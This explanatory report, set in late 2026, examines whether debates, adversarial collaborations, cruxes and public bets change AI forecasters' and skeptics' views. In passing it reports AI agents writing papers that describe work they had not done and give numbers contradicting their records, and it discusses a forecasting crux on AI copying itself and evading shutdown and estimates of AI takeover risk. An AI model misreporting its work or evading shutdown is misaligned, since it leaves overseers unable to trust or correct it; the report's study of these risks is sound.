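The two sides agree more substantially on policy. Alexander had already called Narayanan and Kapoor perhaps "75% allies" because they too wanted transparency and protection for whistleblowers. But the joint article does not address the harder question of whether governments should stop companies from building or releasing dangerous AI.

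### What would change Narayanan's mind?

The clearest tests came from *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan published in April 2025, before most of this exchange. They discussed what might show that real-world experience matters less than Narayanan thought. Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a general personal assistant appearing in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights without special setup, and that worked well enough for Narayanan to want to use it. Narayanan said that this would be "a big shift" and would significantly change his evaluation. Such an assistant would have overcome about half a dozen obstacles in a year or two, including unreliability, cost and attacks hidden in the text it reads.

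Cotra feared that AI companies might put nearly all their effort into AI research, leaving the public with mediocre products until very capable AI suddenly arrived. The lack of a good assistant would then be falsely reassuring. She therefore proposed checking whether staff inside the companies were letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan said that finding this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

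He also made a partial concession on policy. Cotra asked him to imagine an experiment showing that AI could already guide high-school students through making smallpox. He said some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence were compelling and the pause would actually keep that ability from attackers.

### The evidence in late 2026

Narayanan has not said that any assistant has passed Cotra's first test. In his July 2026 keynote, he reported that accuracy on two benchmarks had risen sharply over about two years of new models, while reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points. His team's measures of reliability included whether an agent gets the same result each time and whether it can detect when it has failed. The small gain in reliability is a reason to doubt that any assistant had passed the test by July, but Cotra worded the test so that it depends on whether Narayanan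 himself would want to use a particular assistant, and benchmarks can't settle that.

Evidence on the second test is mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of difficult coding tasks for running models. Companies are clearly delegating a lot of research work. But an employee who gives an agent a three-hour task still decides what needs doing, and Cotra had asked about AI making such decisions. METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to the inside view she wanted, but most of its best evidence is secret.

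Parts of the joint article now look wrong. In May 2026 Google reported that its agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan published a critique with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they accepted that there was growing evidence that agents can work almost unaided for very long periods on certain tasks. Six months earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had signed the joint article's forecast that AI would not be able to do this before strong AGI.

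METR's assessment of Anthropic also casts doubt on the forecast that partly automating research would not speed it up dramatically, though that forecast may still hold at some other companies.

Both sides also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts, OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem shows that they were probably too cautious. Tests of open-ended research in other fields have gone much worse for AI:

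- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested nine agents on research directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers that the agents wrote met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted their records.
- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.
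- Kapoor's team gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' authors scored its work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*.

Kapoor's agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it settled on ideas too early and reviewed its own work too leniently. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges may have preferred their own solutions. Some outside experts thought tighter controls on the agent would fix part of the problem. Still, in all three tests, agents fell well short of researchers on open-ended work, which is a good reason not to treat the mathematical results as typical of science.

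The economic evidence is less informative. In May, Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument because growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But the scenario's authors had also signed a forecast that most people would still have jobs in early 2029, so we can't tell from these figures which side is right.

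### Did either side move?

The exchange does not appear to have changed any of the AI Futures Project's forecast dates, since the group attributed its revisions to its models and new data. Narayanan and Kapoor had given no dates, and they still expect adaptation to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed how they treat recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and they mentioned their doubts about what it would mean for their thesis only in a footnote. In July 2026 Narayanan said near the start of a keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He now thought companies could achieve some version of recursive self-improvement in the laboratory. He denied that this would automatically lead to humanlike AI, superintelligence or mass unemployment, partly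 because AI is much better at work that a computer can check than at creative work.

On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Its first listed research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. This is a real change of practice for researchers who had once written little about the subject. The debates probably contributed, since the scenario's authors had pressed them on this point, and so, probably, did AI companies' announcements that they were trying to automate AI research. Before the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor had also planned to turn one of their projects into an early warning system for AI abilities.

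Their policy views have changed less. Thompson had agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government action. They replied in May that such action tends to restrict companies before anyone has shown harm, to burden people who are not responsible for the harm, and to bypass normal lawmaking. They were open to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare, but they still thought trying to keep most people from getting powerful AI would fail. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, and they see no equivalent for AI.

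In their joint article, the two sides promised further work on measurements that could show early which of the two futures was approaching. Kapoor's research tests could provide such measurements, and his team plans to repeat them with better models. The two sides do not appear to have agreed on what score would change either side's forecast.

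## Do structured exchanges between forecasters and skeptics change their views?

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for evidence that would change people's forecasts, and has done so more systematically than the signatories of the joint article. It twice had people with opposing views on AI risk argue for weeks or months and recorded what they believed at the end. It later worked with METR on a survey about which test results would change people's minds.

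### The persuasion tournament

The institute ran its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, about half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so prizes for accuracy alone give people little reason to think hard about it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had made a similar criticism of ordinary forecasting tournaments a few months earlier. The institute therefore also gave participants an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

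After four months of discussion, neither group had changed its views much, and the two remained far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

This surprised the organisers because disagreement from a careful, well-informed person is evidence that should usually move someone at least a little towards that person's view. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their own views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants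 were.

The overestimates are better evidence of bias than the pattern of ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. An unbiased forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would show the same pattern. Neither finding explains why the superforecasters did not change their views.

Critics offered simpler explanations. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird thought that discussion had dwindled as the tournament went on. The institute designed its next study partly to test these criticisms.

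### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. The institute chose 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. It then recruited 11 people it expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the first of these recruits, and the institute found others among AI safety researchers and at groups such as Epoch.

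The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive, and they questioned AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's views. All 22 participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

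| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Raised their forecast | 5, plus one who fixed a typing error | 0 |
| Lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. But GPT-4 had come out just before the study began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts cited policy responses to AI, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six clearly credited the discussions. The study had no control group of similar people who made the same forecasts without debating, so there is no way to tell how much of the change would have happened anyway.

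One skeptic saw about a 50% chance of revising their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. Because a forecast should already reflect any expected increase, the skeptic raised it tenfold, though only to one in ten million.

Scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects report more change in their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said the question was too complicated for a yes or no answer. Some of these scholars had run new studies together, which gave them new evidence. Participants in the AI project mostly had each other's arguments, which Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge was not much new evidence.

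### Why they still disagreed

The study suggests that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. For example, both groups listed the skeptics' main arguments as the difficulty of killing everyone and the reliance of the case for AI risk on theory. The report describes this as "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in its summary, but as "strong evidence" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can repeat an argument without having taken it seriously, and some participants complained that the other side had missed their point.

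It answers the critics well, though, because the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on this one subject, with opponents whom people worried about AI had helped to choose, and their estimates still ended near 0.1%.

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. They agreed more about the risk of bad outcomes in the long run than about the risk this century. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Before 2100, the figures were 7.6% and 35%. The median skeptic expected that in 2450 AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed,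 as it is between *AI 2027* and its critics.

The groups also reasoned differently. Skeptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent steps with a 50% chance each, the first method gives about a 3% chance of extinction, while the second gives about a 3% chance of survival, and so a 97% chance of extinction. More facts about AI may not settle which list to start from. The skeptics also trusted historical patterns, in which the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments about what a more intelligent species would do to a less intelligent one.

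### How to score a crux

The institute also tested whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things by 2030. If so, there should be a crux, a question about the next few years whose answer would bring the groups' views closer together. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute collected forecasts on the most promising.

To score a crux, each person estimates how likely a "yes" is and what their risk forecast would be after a yes. Their forecast after a "no" then follows, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average out to the present one. In this invented example, Ann is worried about AI and Ben is not:

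| | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 40% | 10% | |
| Risk forecast now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Risk forecast after a yes | 32% | 5.5% | 26.5 points |
| Risk forecast after a no | 12% | 0.5% | 11.5 points |

The expected gap is

p × (gap after a yes) + (1 − p) × (gap after a no)

where p is a compromise between their two estimates of a yes. The institute converts each estimate to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the square root. Ann's odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and Ben's are 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, which gives combined odds of 0.27, or a probability of about 21%. The expected gap is 0.21 × 26.5 + 0.79 × 11.5, or about 14.7 points. The crux should therefore close 4.3 of the 19 points, or 23% of the disagreement.

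A yes would push Ann and Ben further apart, but the crux still scores well because a no is more likely and would greatly reassure Ann. The high score also depends on their disagreeing about how likely a yes is. If both thought it 40% likely, each would expect their own estimate to stay the same on average, and the expected gap would still be 19 points, unless the answer could make Ben the more worried of the two. The institute's own score measures gaps on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities, but the idea is the same.

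### The best cruxes

None of the real cruxes came close to 23%. For some of them, the table lists each group's median probability and the expected effect for the median pair of opponents.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% smaller |
| A robot run by AI assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% smaller |
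| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% smaller |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 1.6% larger |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 10.3% larger |

The METR question, in one of two versions, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. Like Ann and Ben's question, it would narrow disagreement mainly if the answer is no. If METR finds nothing of the kind, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to about 23%. A yes would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, but only to 1%. In the report's example pair, the gap is now 22.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues expect it to shrink to 21.5, though weighting the pair's two possible gaps directly gives 21.7.

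Such small effects are partly unavoidable. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% would be inconsistent to see more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because that chance alone would put the forecast above 0.1%. The year 2030 also comes early in a forecast that runs to 2100.

The question about safety researchers would widen the gap because only one side trusts them. If three of the five researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's median forecast would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their forecasts. Each group's most informative question by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds.

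Economic growth was a poor crux for a different reason. Participants disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no effect. Some thought such growth would prove that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. So even if Epoch AI and its critics settled their argument about explosive growth, people would still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

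### Which cruxes have been settled?

The mathematics question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's open problems or a Millennium Prize problem. The answer already appears to be yes, because OpenAI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, although a panel makes the final decision under the rules. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but neither expected it to change their risk forecasts much. The median risk forecast if the answer was yes was 0.12% among skeptics and 20% among concerned participants.

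The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have asked the 22 participants for new forecasts since, so nobody can check whether they changed their views as they predicted. Most of the other questions remain open until 2030. Paul Christiano, one of the five named safety researchers, became more worried after METR's assessment of Anthropic, so he at least is not moving towards a lower estimate. The METR question may be hard to judge. One reader of the institute's announcement on LessWrong asked whether an AI counts as evading shutdown if spare copies of it restart automatically, or only if it can break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

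Evidence from the study suggests that people predict their own changes of mind poorly. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, but several lowered them within weeks because of policy news. The institute also asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. The concerned group's median forecast of the risk if these disasters happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, and 17%, below their starting forecast, when they spent about an hour. The scores for individual cruxes are therefore rough, and with only 11 people in each group, chance also affects much of the ranking.

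### METR's pilot study

METR (2025) used a similar approach for the narrower question of how much faster progress will become if AI automates AI research. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it surveyed eight people experienced in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast as before, increasing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

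| Chance of a threefold speed-up | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no further information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that seeing how AI does on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. That isn't directly comparable to the 5% from the best crux of 2023, because METR compared the groups' forecasts only after a yes. Suppose that both groups think a yes is 30% likely, and treat each group as one person. To keep their overall forecast at 8%, the superforecasters would have to drop to about 4% after a no, while the experts would stay near 20%. The gap would then be 2.5 points after a yes and 16 after a no. Weighted by likelihood, that averages 12 points, the same as the current gap. The result is still useful because it identifies a test that superforecasters would find persuasive.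 They and the experts agreed that high scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would be weak evidence, since many already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027.

The groups disagreed much more about what a speed-up would do to society. The survey covered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold speed-up. Experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and doubted that even AGI would overcome physical limits so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish progress in the laboratory from change outside it.

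METR called the results only suggestive. The sample had just 18 people, the experts did not represent AI researchers in general, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes the superforecasters' 8% estimate look low. But that finding covers one company and uses a different measure, and the survey question requires a threefold pace for two full years.

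### Agreeing and being right

An exchange that brings people's views closer together can also make them less accurate. The 2022 tournament offers a partial test, because 38 of its short-term questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. For example, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

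If the superforecasters had persuaded the experts on such questions, the two groups would have agreed more, but the experts would have been less accurate. The experts' greater accuracy counts slightly in their favour on AI, but being right about how fast AI improves doesn't make someone right about whether it will kill people. The skeptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century, so faster progress by itself gives them little reason to change their minds about extinction.

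## Do public debates and bets change anyone's forecast?

The Forecasting Research Institute recorded its participants' beliefs before and after they argued. Public arguments about AI rarely come with such a record. Sometimes an audience votes, a bettor concedes, or a commentator explains a change of mind, and each measures something different.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four researchers debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared a Turing Award for their work on machine learning.

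*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gives the opening vote as 67% for the motion and 33% against. Six days after the event, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. Global Nerdy puts the shift at 4 points and explains that the skeptics won because they gained votes. Almost two-thirds of the audience still supported the motion.

The three-point change is a net figure, so many more people may have switched. The vote would end at 64 to 36 if 3% of voters moved to the skeptics and nobody moved the other way, or if 36% moved to the skeptics and all 33% who began as skeptics moved to the other side. The result would also be about 64% if nobody switched but one in eight of the motion's supporters skipped the second vote.

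The vote is also weak evidence about people's forecasts. The motion had no date and no probability, so a person who thought the risk was 5% could reasonably have voted either way. Someone whose estimate fell from 50% to 10% during the debate could have voted "yes" twice. And because the side that gains votes wins, partisans can help their side by voting against it before the debate and for it afterward.

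### Bets and what they reveal

Bettors have to agree on a date and a test, which makes a bet more precise than a vote. The stakes also put a limit on what each side believes. Someone who risks S to win W should expect to come out ahead only if their chance of winning is above

S / (S + W)

On 30 December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their bet, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work on each. Seven are tasks such as following a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other three are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making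 Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage therefore needs AI to do at least one of these three.

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. Readers can infer almost nothing about Marcus's confidence, since he would profit on average even if he thought Brundage had a 90% chance of winning. The two added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The winner chooses which charities receive the money. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

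*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes another bet, which ends this month. One person staked $5,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026, and another staked $25,000 that it wouldn't. The criteria depend on revenue, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that the person who bet on a crash will probably lose.

| Bet | What the side expecting more from AI needs | Its stake against the skeptics' | Its break-even chance | December 2026 |
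|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forum reader and Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | Two of seven milestones by 2030 | $1,500 against $500 | 75% | Skeptics conceded in 2023 |
| Brundage and Marcus, 2024 | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% | Open |
| Besiroglu and Litt, 2025 | Mathematics papers of the highest standard by March 2030 | $250 against $750 | 25% | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
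| The market bet | No crash by the end of 2026 | $25,000 against $5,000 | 83% | Open |

Some offers never become bets. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk to bet on his AGI forecast. When Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025, Marcus offered another bet in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk does not appear to have accepted either offer, though Marcus would have won the second bet.

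Someone who bets on a disaster that would kill them could not use winnings paid afterward. One solution is to pay the pessimist first. According to a comment on the 2022 bet, the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in advance and will get his winnings if the world still exists on 1 January 2030.

### Did the losers change their forecasts?

In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet in response to a forum post that urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to prepare for dangerous AI within three to seven years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could unload a dishwasher. Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one would happen by 2026, or 3 to 1 in their own favour for 2030.

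The post's author, with whom Barnett and Besiroglu were arguing, changed course first, retracting the post as unconstructive and praising the offer of a bet. But the author also agreed to take the 2026 version of the bet, and so seems to have regretted the tone more than the forecast. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December.

Barnett changed his stated forecast, but not because of the bet. He had announced in November 2022, four months before he conceded, that he expected to lose, and had written about his new timelines. He later thought the bet had been a bad one even for someone with fairly long timelines, because the trends on several of the tests already pointed to success. Readers had complained at the time that the terms did not match the dispute. The original post gave a 30% chance of being in a world with short timelines, but the 2030 bet was worth taking only for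 someone at least 75% sure of two milestones.

Losing the bet seems to have had less effect on Besiroglu's view of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* cites a podcast episode with Besiroglu and Ege Erdil called "AGI is still 30 years away". That view is consistent with losing the bet, because Barnett had said from the start that good benchmark scores were a long way from an AI that reshapes the economy.

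In March 2025 Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto that by March 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. The AI must work alone, with at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt himself will judge the result (Besiroglu 2025, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*).

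Daniel Litt conceded his bet against AI's math skills three and a half years early. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him in February as expecting to lose. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in early August, just after OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results, although AI had not yet met the terms of the bet. When he made the bet, he thought high-quality AI research in mathematics was probably a couple of decades off. He now expects to see an *Annals*-level paper very soon.

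Litt is the clearest case of a losing bettor who changed a forecast, and he changed it because of new results. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, AI does excellent work in a small part of mathematics and makes up for missing human skills with superhuman ones, such as how much it knows. His concession is credible because he was the judge and could have waited until 2030 to concede.

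Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree beforehand on what an outcome would mean. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had thought this twice as likely, someone who trusted them equally before should now favour his judgement by 2 to 1, which is a modest update. A single event rarely justifies a larger one when neither side was confident.

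### Dwarkesh Patel's change of view

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, was known in 2025 for doubting that AI would soon replace office workers. That June, he disputed the idea that big companies were slow to use AI because their managers were stodgy (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building AI tools to produce his show and found it hard to get humanlike work out of them. He attributed this to their lack of continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it.

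Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, supported this by pointing out that AI companies were paying for simulated workplaces in which models could practise using a web browser or Excel. If AI were about to learn on the job as people do, there would be little point in teaching it these skills one at a time.

On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He said that debates and new evidence had changed his views over the previous three months.

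The evidence included OpenAI's report that its heaviest users of AI had gone from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer, and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mathematics impressed Patel most, especially OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Since a mathematical proof isn't automatically evidence about superintelligence, he gave an argument to connect the two. He reasoned that mathematicians want understanding, which AI rarely supplies, while AI companies mostly want methods that measurably work, so solving many well-defined problems should be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

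Patel had discussed this connection with others. On 11 September he released *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, and six days later he released *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview partly about what progress in mathematics implies for automated AI research. He also thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for helping with the essay. So forecasters probably influenced him, but they had been making similar arguments for years, and he changed his mind only when the mathematical results arrived.

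His interview with Christiano is unlikely to have been decisive, because *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) came out on 16 November, three days after the essay, though the two may have talked earlier. In the interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that time at nearer 10% than 1%. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that the interview added "further fuel" to a change of view that recent events had already started.

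Patel has kept most of his 2025 diagnosis. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says AI is still worse than people at almost everything and cannot edit his videos. He no longer thinks these weaknesses will hold progress back for long, because AI that is good only at AI research could build successors that are good at the rest. An argument about continual learning alone would therefore no longer change his forecast much.

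### Skeptics who were not persuaded

One reader told Patel that nothing like this was happening in a job where people used AI every day. Patel mostly agreed about ordinary jobs, so the objection doesn't weaken his argument about research. Cindy Wu raised a harder problem. She said someone has to turn vague goals into measurements that AI can't cheat on, and that this may be most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that AI researchers already have good measurements, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. The gains from data came mainly from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

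That answer is good for general training data but weaker for skills such as running a company or treating patients, where useful data may take years to collect. Tadepalli, who shares this doubt, points out that people with long timelines usually expect such gaps to slow AI down. They could therefore accept every number in METR's assessment without changing their forecasts.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. A skeptic can accept that AI will help build better AI and still doubt that this will transform the world within a few years. This position is sensible, but it makes skeptics hard to count, since someone who holds it may look like a convert.

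Erdil seems to have changed his forecast before his public debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, and there is no sign that either man changed his forecast during it. In the debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), released on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Patel was surprised by how much they agreed. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, about 15 years earlier than his forecast of March 2025, although the two forecasts use slightly different milestones. He already gave a 15% chance of human-level AI by 2030 in that earlier forecast, so most of his change is about the 2030s, and he remains skeptical about the next two years.

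### Whose changes become public?

Audience members can easily change their minds, but a vote records only which side they prefer. Debaters have much more to lose by changing theirs, because organisers invite them to disagree and their supporters expect them to keep disagreeing. This may be partly why the debates with Narayanan and Kapoor led to so few changes in forecast dates. Bettors must eventually concede if they lose, but only on the exact terms of the bet, and they can change their minds long before they pay. Barnett already expected to lose four months before he conceded, and Litt six months before.

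Commentators choose whether to announce a change in their forecasts. A reversal can be embarrassing, but it also attracts attention, while an essay reporting no change is dull. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 commentators shorten their timelines in some month. If half of them write about it, but only 2% of the other 900 write that their views haven't changed, readers will see 50 essays reporting a change and 18 reporting none, so almost three-quarters of the essays will report a change that only a tenth of commentators made.

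The bias can favour either side. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin recalls publishing an explanation of why timelines were getting longer just as opinion reversed. Announcements can also come late. Mowshowitz thought many of November's converts were making an update they should have made months earlier. A burst of public conversions may therefore make opinion seem to have changed faster and more widely than it did. The LEAP panel is a better guide to how many people have changed their minds, because its members answer whether or not they have anything new to say.
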